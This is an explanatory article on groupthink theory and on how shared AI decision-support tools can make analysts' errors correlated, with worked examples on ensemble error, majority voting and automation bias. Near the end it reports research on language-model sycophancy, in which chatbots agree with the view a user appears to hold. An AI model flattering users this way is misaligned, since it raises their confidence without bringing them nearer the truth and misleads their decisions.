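# Groupthink and AI decision support: how machine recommendations shape collective judgment in intelligence and military teams

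## What is groupthink, and what changes when a machine gives the advice?

Groupthink is a term from social psychology for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the choice in front of them. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis set out the theory in 1971, based on failures of American foreign policy, chiefly the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Journalists, managers and official inquiries now use the word for almost any mistake that many people made together.

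Writers on intelligence and military affairs now also apply the idea of groupthink to artificial intelligence. Armed forces and intelligence services are adopting software that sifts data and recommends conclusions, and it is reasonable to worry that analysts who all consult the same software may reach the same wrong answer. It is less clear whether "groupthink" is the right name for this, because Janis wrote about people who influence one another, and two analysts who use the same program may never have met.

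### Janis's theory and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The planners had assumed that his army was weak, that his air force was ineffective and that he could not put down an uprising at home. President Kennedy and his advisers accepted these assumptions. Janis later wrote, in a passage quoted in EBSCO's overview of groupthink, that the idea came to him while he was reading about the invasion in a history by Arthur Schlesinger, one of those advisers. He wanted to know how such able people could have believed in the plan.

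He answered that they had valued their unity too highly. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review of the theory, quote his 1972 definition, which says that groupthink sets in when the "strivings for unanimity" of a cohesive in-group's members "override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

Janis named the conditions that produce this state. Cohesion comes first, and he held it to be necessary but not sufficient. To it he added faults in the way the group is organised: insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no methodical procedure for reaching decisions, and members who share a background and an ideology. The last ingredient is a stressful situation. The group faces a serious threat and sees little hope of a better option than the leader's, or it has lost confidence after recent failures, a very hard task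 or a moral dilemma. Under these conditions, Janis argued, eight symptoms appear:

- an illusion of invulnerability;
- unquestioned belief in the group's own morality;
- collective rationalisation, by which members explain warnings away;
- stereotyped views of opponents;
- self-censorship of doubts;
- an illusion of unanimity, in which silence counts as assent;
- direct pressure on anyone who dissents;
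- "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group.

Several of these symptoms are easy to see in the Bay of Pigs case. The planners underrated Castro and his forces. Schlesinger had serious doubts but muted them in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, acted as what Janis called a mindguard when he took Schlesinger aside and told him to stop pressing his objections. The symptoms lead to defects in the decision, and Janis listed seven, including surveying too few options, searching poorly for information and making no plan for failure.

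Janis also proposed remedies, all meant to change how people deal with one another. Leaders should hold back their own preferences and invite objections. The group should bring in outside experts, periodically split into subgroups that meet separately, and hold a "second-chance" meeting after reaching a provisional consensus.

### How well the theory has survived testing

Janis worked backwards from outcomes. According to Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), he compared four disasters (Pearl Harbor, the crossing into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successes (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis) to find what distinguished them. Aldag and Fuller object that people who know a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer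 used records that Janis had not seen to argue that Kennedy and Johnson took more outside advice, and relied more on their own reading of events, than the theory allows.

Experiments have given the least support to cohesion, the condition that Janis thought essential to groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers asked teams of undergraduates to decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams consisted of acquaintances and others of strangers, and she had trained the leaders either to invite views or to press their own. Teams whose leaders invited views proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members knew one another made no difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Esser also cites an analysis that pooled nine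 laboratory studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality, though there was some evidence of a harmful effect in large groups whose cohesion comes from personal liking.

Historical cases also suggest that cohesion is only weakly linked to groupthink. In 1989, Clark McCauley re-examined eight decisions from Janis's own material and classed six as groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion did not distinguish the bad decisions from the good ones. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded ten cases and confirmed Janis's sorting of his original seven into groupthink and careful decision-making. But when they tested the causal chain, they found a strong link from faulty organisation and procedure to the drive for agreement, and only a weak one from cohesion.

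Marlene Turner and her colleagues, Esser reports, defend the theory by arguing that most experimenters never created real cohesion, because their subjects did not see themselves as a group. To create cohesion, Turner's team had members discuss their similarities and wear group labels. The team also threatened to use a videotape to humiliate some groups if they performed badly. Groups with both high cohesion and high threat made poor decisions, as Janis would predict, but groups with neither also did, which he would not have predicted.

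The evidence on leadership is stronger. Esser finds relatively consistent support for the claim that directive leaders narrow discussion, and some support for the claim that poor procedures do harm. Aldag and Fuller accept the finding on leaders but think it is close to a tautology, since a group will discuss few alternatives if its leader does not allow open discussion of them.

No experiment has covered the whole theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in a quarter of a century. They noted that few experimenters had managed to produce a defective decision, which is the outcome the theory is meant to explain. The most damaging single test was Won-Woo Park's in 2000, which checked 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that two came out as Janis predicted and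 seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction. The research is also limited as a guide to intelligence and military teams. Aldag and Fuller found that the experimenters had relied entirely on students facing hypothetical or simulated problems, and had never tested military strategists or other working decision-makers.

In *So Right It's Wrong*, Robert Baron (2005) argued from this record that the symptoms of groupthink are real but that Janis misidentified the conditions that cause them. People suppress dissent and overrate their own side in many ordinary groups, without any crisis or special closeness. Baron proposed a looser set of conditions, in which members identify with the group, the group has visible norms, and individuals doubt their own ability to judge. If he is right, a routine meeting of analysts is as exposed to groupthink as a war cabinet. But much of what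 remains of the theory is the general psychology of conformity, which is older than Janis's work. Solomon Asch had shown in the 1950s that many people will go along with a plainly mistaken majority.

Scholars give different accounts of why the word "groupthink" has lasted. Esser credits the theory with stimulating research and says it is too early to pass judgment on it. Turner and Pratkanis point to its intuitive appeal, and to the irony that scholars accepted a warning against conformity so uncritically. Aldag, who is harsher, says the theory makes a really good story and that people use the name in at least four senses, from excessive agreement-seeking to any group process that comes before a bad result. The last sense is circular. Most people who write about AI seem to use the first, which is harmless enough but carries none of the authority of Janis's full model, and that model has little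 authority anyway.

### The Iraq estimate: one source that looked like several

The best-known official diagnosis of groupthink in intelligence work concerned Iraq's weapons and did not involve AI. In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgment, which concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004), in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, partly blamed a "group think" dynamic. It found that analysts, collectors and managers had presumed the weapons existed, treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive, played down contrary evidence, and left unused the agencies' procedures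 for challenging assumptions. The signs of groupthink it named were the examination of few alternatives, selective information gathering, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalisation.

That is not enough by Janis's own standard. Aldag and Fuller quote him as insisting in 1989 that an investigator should find practically all eight symptoms, along with the conditions that produce them and the defects that follow. The intelligence community also doesn't look much like a cohesive in-group. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, describes sixteen loosely connected agencies that try to cooperate but sometimes have conflicting aims. The committee was using "groupthink" in its everyday sense, to mean a presumption that nearly everyone shared.

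It also described two faults that have little to do with a wish for harmony. The first, which it called "layering," was that analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. The second concerned how few sources lay behind many reports. The claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him, but the analysts behind the estimate had never interviewed him. His statements reached Washington as a long series of separate reports. A few other informants seemed to support him, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled one of them a fabricator. An analyst who counted the reports rather than the people behind them would have greatly overestimated the evidence. If several agencies agree because they all relied on the same source,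 their agreement is not additional evidence.

### Software in the analyst's day

A decision-support system is software that sorts, summarises or analyses data to help people make a decision, and may also recommend an answer or an action. People who work with such a system on a shared task form a human–machine team, in which the people have the formal authority to decide.

Intelligence analysts work between the collectors, who intercept messages or task satellites, and the policy-makers, who act. Hastie divides a typical estimate into five steps: define the problem, acquire information, decide when to stop acquiring it, combine it into a judgment, and give the response. He adds that the same steps apply to a single analyst, a team or an automated system.

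Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether an armoured brigade across the border is preparing to attack or is only on exercise. Overnight, a decision-support system searches 9,000 satellite images and intercepted messages. In the morning it shows the analyst the forty items it ranks as most relevant, a one-page summary, and its conclusion that there is an 80 per cent chance the brigade is on exercise. The analyst opens some of the forty, perhaps looks at a few of the other 8,960, talks to four colleagues who have seen the same results, and signs an assessment. The decision is formally hers, but the software has already gathered most of the evidence, suggested when to stop looking, and offered a way of combining what was found.

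That matters because a team knows more than any one member does, and its members' different views offset one another, which helps "damp errors", in Hastie's phrase. He therefore wants variety while a team is gathering information and convergence only at the end. Five colleagues who start from the same forty items have converged at the first step. They also may not find out if their estimate is wrong, because Hastie notes that analysts seldom learn how their estimates turned out, and for many important questions never can.

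### The Carnegie workshop

The claim that AI affects groupthink comes largely from expert argument. A frequently cited example is *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Chivvis and Kavanagh invented a crisis in which China blockades Taiwan and asked a group of experts on technology and the region how AI would change the way American leaders make decisions.

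They thought an AI assistant could either reduce groupthink or make it worse. It might break up a premature consensus by offering unconventional ideas, by checking that leaders had looked at every major option, or by attacking the preferred strategy as a red team would (a group assigned to argue the opponent's or the sceptic's side). But if leaders trust the system too much, they may all converge on its view, and an analyst may hesitate to contradict something that everyone else believes to be all-knowing. One participant compared an AI at the National Security Council to having Henry Kissinger in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that keeping a human in the decision loop may not prevent the AI from "effectively running the show", and that much would depend on users' training and experience.

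One episode in the workshop suggests that experts would not trust an AI blindly. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and how its advice compared with that of the people at the table. They treated it as another adviser whose advice they needed reasons to trust. However, these were specialists in a discussion, without a real deadline or blockade. Chivvis and Kavanagh report what the participants thought. They took no measurements, had no comparison group that decided without the AI, and did not score the decisions. The workshop is a good source of hypotheses, but it cannot show whether either of the two effects occurs or which is larger.

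### Four processes that share a name

"AI groupthink" can refer to at least four different processes, any of which can lead the five analysts in the brigade example to the same wrong answer.

One reason a team may accept a machine's recommendation is pressure to agree with colleagues. An analyst doubts the system's 80 per cent figure, sees that the other four accept it, and keeps quiet. Janis described the same process, but in his account the group agreed on the leader's favourite plan rather than a system's conclusion. Because the analyst already has doubts, a secret ballot or a better chairman might bring them out.

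In shared deference to the machine, all five analysts trust the system more than its record justifies, and none of them opens the intercept that would have contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. People rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, so they act on its errors or miss what it misses. Nobody is keeping quiet about a doubt, so a secret ballot would return five sincere votes for "exercise". The Kissinger comparison blurs this case with the previous one, because an analyst who believes the AI behaves exactly like one who dares not contradict it in front of others.

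A cascade can mislead a team because its members judge in sequence, and each sees the earlier judgments. The first analyst accepts the recommendation and writes it up. The second has doubts but reads the note, assumes its author had good grounds, and signs. The third now has two notes to weigh against her own doubts. Each analyst may be reasoning sensibly, but the fifth signature adds almost no evidence to the first. The layering that the Senate committee found in the Iraq estimate is a closely related problem.

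The fourth process is identical error from a common tool, which can happen among people who have no contact with each other. Suppose three agencies have bought the same image-recognition program, and it mistakes missile launchers under tarpaulins for fuel lorries. Each agency asks one analyst whether there are launchers near the border, and none of the three knows that the others are working on it. They distrust the program's percentages and open every image it flags. But the program has classified the launchers as lorries and never flagged those images, so each analyst reports that there are no launchers. A minister sees that the three reports agree and concludes that the matter is settled, although all three depend on the same program, as earlier reports depended on Curveball.

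Nothing in this story requires a group. It involves no cohesion, domineering leader, stress, self-censorship or copying, so Janis's remedies would do little to help. There is no leader who could be asked to stay impartial. The three offices already deliberate entirely apart, as Janis advised for subgroups, and this makes matters worse in one respect, because the separation persuades the minister that their reports are independent. A devil's advocate in any of the offices could insist that launchers might be there, but would have to argue from the same filtered pictures. An outside expert would help only by bringing other evidence or asking to see the raw images.

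In practice the four processes mix. A shared program can introduce an error, people can accept it out of deference, and the one person who noticed can stay silent to preserve harmony. Anyone trying to prevent this still has to know which processes are at work. Encouraging dissent helps when people have doubts they do not voice. The three analysts have no doubts, so they need someone to check the lorries by eye or run the images through a program that makes different mistakes.

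## How can a group get worse when each member gets better advice?

The three matching reports misled the minister because all three offices used the same program, which made the same mistake in each. Software that makes fewer mistakes than the analysts will not necessarily make their team more accurate. A team also relies on its members' differences to offset their mistakes, as Hastie pointed out, and a shared tool can make the members more accurate while reducing those differences.

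### Three estimates and a tool

Suppose three analysts estimate how many tanks a brigade can field. The true number is 100, and their estimates are 80, 100 and 130. Their chief doesn't know the true number, so he takes the average, 103.3. Then a decision-support system gives all three analysts an estimate of 110. They partly trust it, so each moves halfway towards it, to 95, 105 and 120.

Statisticians usually square such errors, which makes over- and underestimates count equally and gives large mistakes extra weight. The analysts began with errors of 20, 0 and 30, whose squares (400, 0 and 900) average 433. After the advice, their errors are 5, 5 and 20, and the average squared error is 150. The analyst who had been right is now slightly wrong, but the three are much more accurate on average. Yet the team's average estimate has moved from 103.3 to 106.7, and its squared error has risen from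 11 to 44.

A short identity accounts for this:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. It fell from 422 before the advice to 106 afterwards. The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus this variance, so it was 433 − 422 = 11 before the advice and 150 − 106 = 44 after. The group's error rose because the advice reduced the variance by more than it reduced the members' average error.

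*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the proof, which needs only school algebra. Each member's error equals the group's error plus that member's distance from the group's average. Squaring this sum and averaging it over the members gives three terms: the group's squared error, the variance, and a cross term that multiplies the group's error by the members' average distance from the mean. Distances above and below a mean add up to zero, so the cross term is zero, and the other terms can be rearranged to give the identity. It holds for any set of numbers, including probabilities, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is exact only for squared error, although mathematicians have extended it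 to some other ways of scoring forecasts.

The tool in this example has a squared error of 100, compared with 433 for the average analyst and 11 for the team's average. Moving toward its recommendation therefore made the analysts more accurate on average but made the team's average less accurate. If the tool had recommended 95 instead of 110, the revised estimates would have been 87.5, 97.5 and 112.5. The variance would have fallen by the same amount, since moving everyone halfway to any single number cuts it to a quarter. But the team's average would have been 99.2, with a squared error below 1. For this team, any recommendation between 90 and 103.3 improves the average, and anything outside that range makes it worse.

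Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of people's judgments, can therefore occur with either result. Variety is also not valuable in itself. If a fourth analyst who guesses 180 joins the original team, the variance of the team's guesses more than triples, and its squared error rises from 11 to 506.

### The same effect among earnings forecasters

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize, a website where financial professionals, students and other amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before forecasting, users could open a page showing the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts, and the site logged who did. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, Da and Huang compared the forecasts of users who had opened the page with those of users who had not.

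Those who had looked were individually more accurate in 54 per cent of the comparisons. But the average forecast of those who had not looked was closer to the truth in 59 per cent, and their forecasts were more varied about as often. Da and Huang used the identity above to explain that the loss of variety outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

People who open the page may already know less, which would bias the comparison. So in 2015 Da and Huang had Estimize hide the information from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks, collect a blind forecast, then reveal everything and let the users revise. For the 13 stocks in the pilot, the blind consensus beat the revised one ten times, lost twice and tied once. These results convinced Estimize to stop showing the consensus in November 2015. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the Estimize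 consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57 per cent of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64 per cent when they could not.

That evidence covers only thirteen stocks, and the users were copying each other rather than a machine. An experiment with AI advisers had a different result. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions about future events with access to a language model. One version of the model followed the practices of highly accurate forecasters, and another was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both improved individual accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. The researchers had predicted that giving people similar advice would make their combined forecast less accurate, but the data did not consistently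 show this.

This is evidence against assuming harm, but six questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and outliers on one of them changed the results considerably. The assistant may also have made participants' answers converge less than a single figure on a screen would, because participants held their own conversations with it and could use it for criticism or background as well as for a number.

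### How many judges is a team worth?

The effective number of judges is the usual measure of lost independence. It is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the actual team's. The calculation starts from correlated error, the tendency of people to be wrong on the same cases more often than by chance. The correlation, ρ, is 0 when one analyst's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 when their errors rise and fall together perfectly.

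Suppose n analysts are equally good, so that each one's errors have the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For m independent analysts it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, where it corrects for similarity among people in the same sample.

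Nine analysts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent analysts. Adding another 91 of the same kind would raise the figure only to 1.98. No number of them could raise it above 2, because the formula's limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Adding one analyst whose errors were unrelated to the others' would help more.

The formula assumes that errors are equally correlated across all pairs of analysts. In practice, pairs differ, and an average correlation can hide a small group whose errors match closely. The formula also ignores constant bias. If all nine analysts overstate enemy strength by a fifth in every report, the correlation will not reflect that bias and averaging will not remove it.

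### When nine analysts vote

Many intelligence questions call for a verdict rather than a number. Suppose nine analysts vote on whether a brigade is about to attack, and the majority decides. Over many such cases, each analyst is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

Suppose each of nine team members has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the team follows the majority. The team is wrong when five or more members are. The chance that exactly k members are wrong is the number of ways of choosing k people from nine, multiplied by 0.3^k and 0.7^(9 − k). That is 7.35 per cent for five, 2.10 for six, 0.39 for seven, 0.04 for eight and almost zero for nine. The total is 9.9 per cent, about a third of each member's error rate.

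Suppose the analysts now get a tool that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to their own. On each case, each analyst independently has a 50 per cent chance of adopting the tool's answer and otherwise ignores it.

1. When the tool is right, an analyst errs only by ignoring it and then making her own mistake. The chance is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent.
2. When the tool is wrong, she errs if she adopts its answer, and also if she ignores it and makes her own mistake. The chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65 per cent.
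3. Over all cases she errs 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25 per cent of the time, down from 30.
4. With nine analysts at 15 per cent, the majority is wrong 0.6 per cent of the time. With nine at 65 per cent, it is wrong 82.8 per cent of the time.
5. Over all cases the majority is wrong 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 82.8 = 17.0 per cent of the time, up from 9.9.

The team has become much less accurate even though every analyst has become more accurate. The correlation between any two analysts' errors has risen from 0 to 0.21, so the nine analysts are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. If they all adopt the tool's answer every time, each analyst and the majority will be wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

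A more accurate tool reverses the result. If half the analysts use the tool, the team does better when the tool is wrong in less than about 11 per cent of cases. If all of them use it, the tool must be wrong in less than 9.9 per cent, which is the team's error rate without it. The threshold is looser under half adoption because the analysts who ignore the tool can sometimes outvote those who follow it when it is wrong.

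| Tool's error rate | Adoption | Each analyst wrong | Majority wrong | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 30% | 9.9% | 0.002% |
| 20% | half the time | 25% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | always | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | half the time | 17.5% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | always | 5% | 5% | 5% |

People tend to keep their own answer when an AI disagrees with them, but they are somewhat more likely to switch when the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of cases and gave it up in 20 per cent.

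With those rates in the example, and a tool that is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, each analyst errs on 24.6 per cent of cases, almost exactly as under half adoption. But the majority errs on 8.6 per cent instead of 17.0, slightly better than with no tool. A researcher who tested analysts only one at a time could not tell these two teams apart, although one makes about twice as many mistakes. Analysts with a deadline and officially approved software may well defer more than the people in these datasets did. Adding the tool's answer only after people have judged would keep their errors separate, but the usual practice is to show it first.

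### Rare failures that everyone shares

On average, a tool that errs on 5 per cent of cases is a clear gain for this team. But it also makes unanimous errors more common, as the last column of the table shows. Without a tool, all nine analysts are wrong together about once in 51,000 cases. With this tool, that happens about once in 970 cases at half adoption and once in 20 at full adoption.

Such failures are harder to catch because a unanimous team gives its chief no warning. Among the independent analysts, three-quarters of the wrong majorities are splits of five to four, which give a chief reason to look again. Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable when the analysts share the good tool. They are wrong about once in 210 times, compared with about once in 2,050 for the independent nine. Kohli found a far larger gap when nine language models served as the judges. Their unanimous verdicts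 were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 0.02 per cent that would be expected if their errors were independent.

Whether shared errors do more damage than independent ones depends on how the judgments combine. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general result about this and illustrate it with two beliefs, each wrong 20 per cent of the time. At that error rate, two sentries watching the same road will both miss an attack 4 per cent of the time if they err independently, but 20 per cent of the time if they always err together. The effect reverses for a raid that needs both a correct weather forecast and a correct estimate of the garrison. Independent errors spoil the raid 36 per cent of the time, and fully shared errors only 20 per cent. Shared errors do more damage wherever one right judgment would have been enough. Warning systems are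 mostly of that kind, because agencies seek second and third opinions so that one of them may catch what the others missed.

An opponent can also make a rare error more common. The 5 per cent error rate describes past cases, and an enemy who learns that a program mistakes covered missile launchers for lorries will cover more launchers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares dependence on a few AI models to planting a single crop variety, which gives the best harvest in normal years but leaves every field open to the same disease.

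The average still matters. A team that refuses the good tool accepts a wrong majority in 9.9 per cent of cases instead of 4.7, and each of those extra mistakes may do some harm too. With half adoption, a unanimous error would have to do about fifty times the harm of any other wrong majority before the team was better off without the tool, while with full adoption twice the harm is enough. A fiftyfold difference is hard to believe for sorting routine photographs but plausible for warning of a surprise attack.

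### Real analysts were never independent

The comparisons so far overstate how well a team does without a tool, because they assume that its members start out independent. Real analysts read the same cables, trained on the same courses and remember the same past failures. The agencies that relied on Curveball made correlated errors without any AI. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Nine forecasters would then be equivalent to 5 independent ones at the low end of that range and 2.6 at the high end. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, based on a large set of human judgments about short texts.

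A tool that would make a group of independent analysts less accurate can improve a group whose errors are already correlated. Suppose that each of the nine analysts adopts the conclusion of a shared report on a random half of cases, and that the report, like the analysts themselves, is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Each analyst still errs on 30 per cent of cases, but their errors now correlate at 0.25, and the majority is wrong 25 per cent of the time instead of the 9.9 per cent expected with independent errors. Software that is wrong 20 per cent of the time would improve that team's judgment even if everyone always copied it. To show that a tool has damaged collective judgment, researchers therefore need to measure how independent the analysts' judgments were before they used it.

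Forecasting records allow a partial test of where the dependence comes from. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Beaumaster and Schrater reanalysed the forecasts of 6,608 participants on 497 resolved questions. Three forecasters were all wrong on the same question 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Even among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions, compared with the 0.15 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

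Some shared errors are unavoidable because certain questions mislead nearly everybody, so Beaumaster and Schrater adjusted for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster, then looked for errors that people still shared. The project had assigned training at random. Pairs who had received the same training were wrong together no more often than pairs with different training (a ratio of 1.00, with very little uncertainty). Pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams in the same year. For groups of three, the ratio was 1.21.

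These ratios are modest. If two analysts would otherwise both be wrong on 9 per cent of questions, a ratio of 1.15 raises that to a little over 10 per cent. The teams were not necessarily worse off, because seeing other people's forecasts may also have made each member right more often. But people who saw the same answers came to share some mistakes, which people who had learned the same method did not. A decision-support system that shows every analyst the same recommendation resembles the team page more than the training course, though the data include no such system.

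Beaumaster and Schrater describe their work on human forecasters as exploratory and warn that team membership may not have been random. If like-minded people tended to end up on the same team, they would have been wrong together more often even without seeing anyone else's forecasts.

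## Why do people accept a wrong recommendation, and do colleagues catch the error?

In the voting example, each analyst copied the tool on a random half of cases, and the analysts did not discuss their answers. In practice, whether analysts accept a wrong answer depends on what they look at, how busy they are and how well the system has worked for them before. Their colleagues might also notice a mistake and say so. Psychologists began testing both questions in the 1990s with pilots and students in simulated cockpits, and researchers have since run similar tests with drones, logic puzzles and language models.

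### How a wrong recommendation gets past one person

Psychologists divide the errors of automation bias into commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Suppose the armoured brigade really is preparing to attack, and one intercepted message asks for blood supplies for its field hospitals. An analyst who reads the message and still approves the system's verdict that the activity is an exercise makes a commission error. If the system ranked the message 300th and she never opened it, she makes an omission error. Omission errors are harder to correct because nothing on her screen gives her a reason to doubt the verdict.

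*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier of the agency's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they never had a good reason to follow the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

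Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who worked without it. But of the roughly eleven errors an average student made with the aid, more than six fell on the twelve events where the aid had failed. The aid therefore made the students' errors more alike, even though they sat in separate cubicles and never spoke to one another.

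Asked afterwards how reliable the aid had been, the students underestimated it, guessing about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, 39 students gave these answers after the flights, and some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

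The error counts don't show why a student obeyed a wrong instruction. The student may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and trusted the aid more. Skitka treats these as competing explanations. A colleague would only need to tell a student who never looked what the gauge shows, but would have to persuade one who had looked to trust it over the aid.

A drone experiment offers a hint that people sometimes see the evidence and then discount it. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports the study, which was done with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets flew over a landscape in poor visibility and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object below was a target. A coloured frame around the object showed an AI's verdict, which they knew could be wrong. When a fast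 version of the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent when it was right. However, a classifier that used only their brain activity, recorded through the scalp, identified the objects correctly in 70.1 per cent of the trials where the AI was wrong. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that people had often registered the object correctly before they went along with the AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a classifier and seventeen people, but it fits the second of Skitka's explanations.

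The same experiment bears on anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a first answer. An analyst who begins the day with "80 per cent exercise" and then reads the message about blood supplies might come down to 65. If she had read the message first, she might have said 30. Baker and colleagues also tested a slower version of the AI, which gave its verdict after people had begun to form their own impression. When this version was misleading, accuracy fell from 90.3 per cent to 61.1. The drop was smaller than with the fast version, and people hesitated more and complied less. But the slow AI was also more accurate, so participants had different experiences with the two versions, and timing may not explain the whole difference.

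### Busy people and reliable machines

People check recommendations less when they have little time or attention to spare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. Skitka's students had to hold a joystick steady the whole time. Wartime staff face greater demands on their attention. A former senior American military official told the news site Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, units run through their list of targets and start to demand new ones faster. Staff then have more targets to check and less time to check each one.

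A good record has a similar effect because checking a reliable system takes a lot of time for each error found. Suppose each conclusion takes ten minutes to check. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, an analyst finds an error for every 200 minutes of checking, on average. If the system improves to one error in 100, finding one takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Most supervisors would tell her to stop checking. The better system makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them will go uncaught in every office that stops checking for the same reason. Skitka kept the aid's reliability constant, so her experiment cannot show how quickly people cut back on checking as a system improves.

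Language models may make it even easier to stop checking, because they supply reasons as well as an answer. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results or using their own judgment. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", and according to the article it includes relying on answers that users know to be wrong. The article gives no sample size or effect size, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its magnitude. If users do rely on answers they know to be wrong, that is the most awkward finding for a team, because a colleague who points out the error would be telling them something they already know.

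Defense One also describes a Princeton paper from February on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold. Ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. An analyst who leans towards "exercise" and discusses the question with a chatbot may come to the meeting more confident but with no new evidence.

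People also reject correct advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a study of lung-cancer scans in which experienced radiologists reached about 60 per cent accuracy and an AI reached 80 per cent. Radiologists working with the AI did better than they did alone, but worse than the AI alone. The article says this is the usual result when the AI is more accurate, and attributes it to people's wish to contribute and their tendency to underestimate the machine. Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance to take advice in their pooled data.

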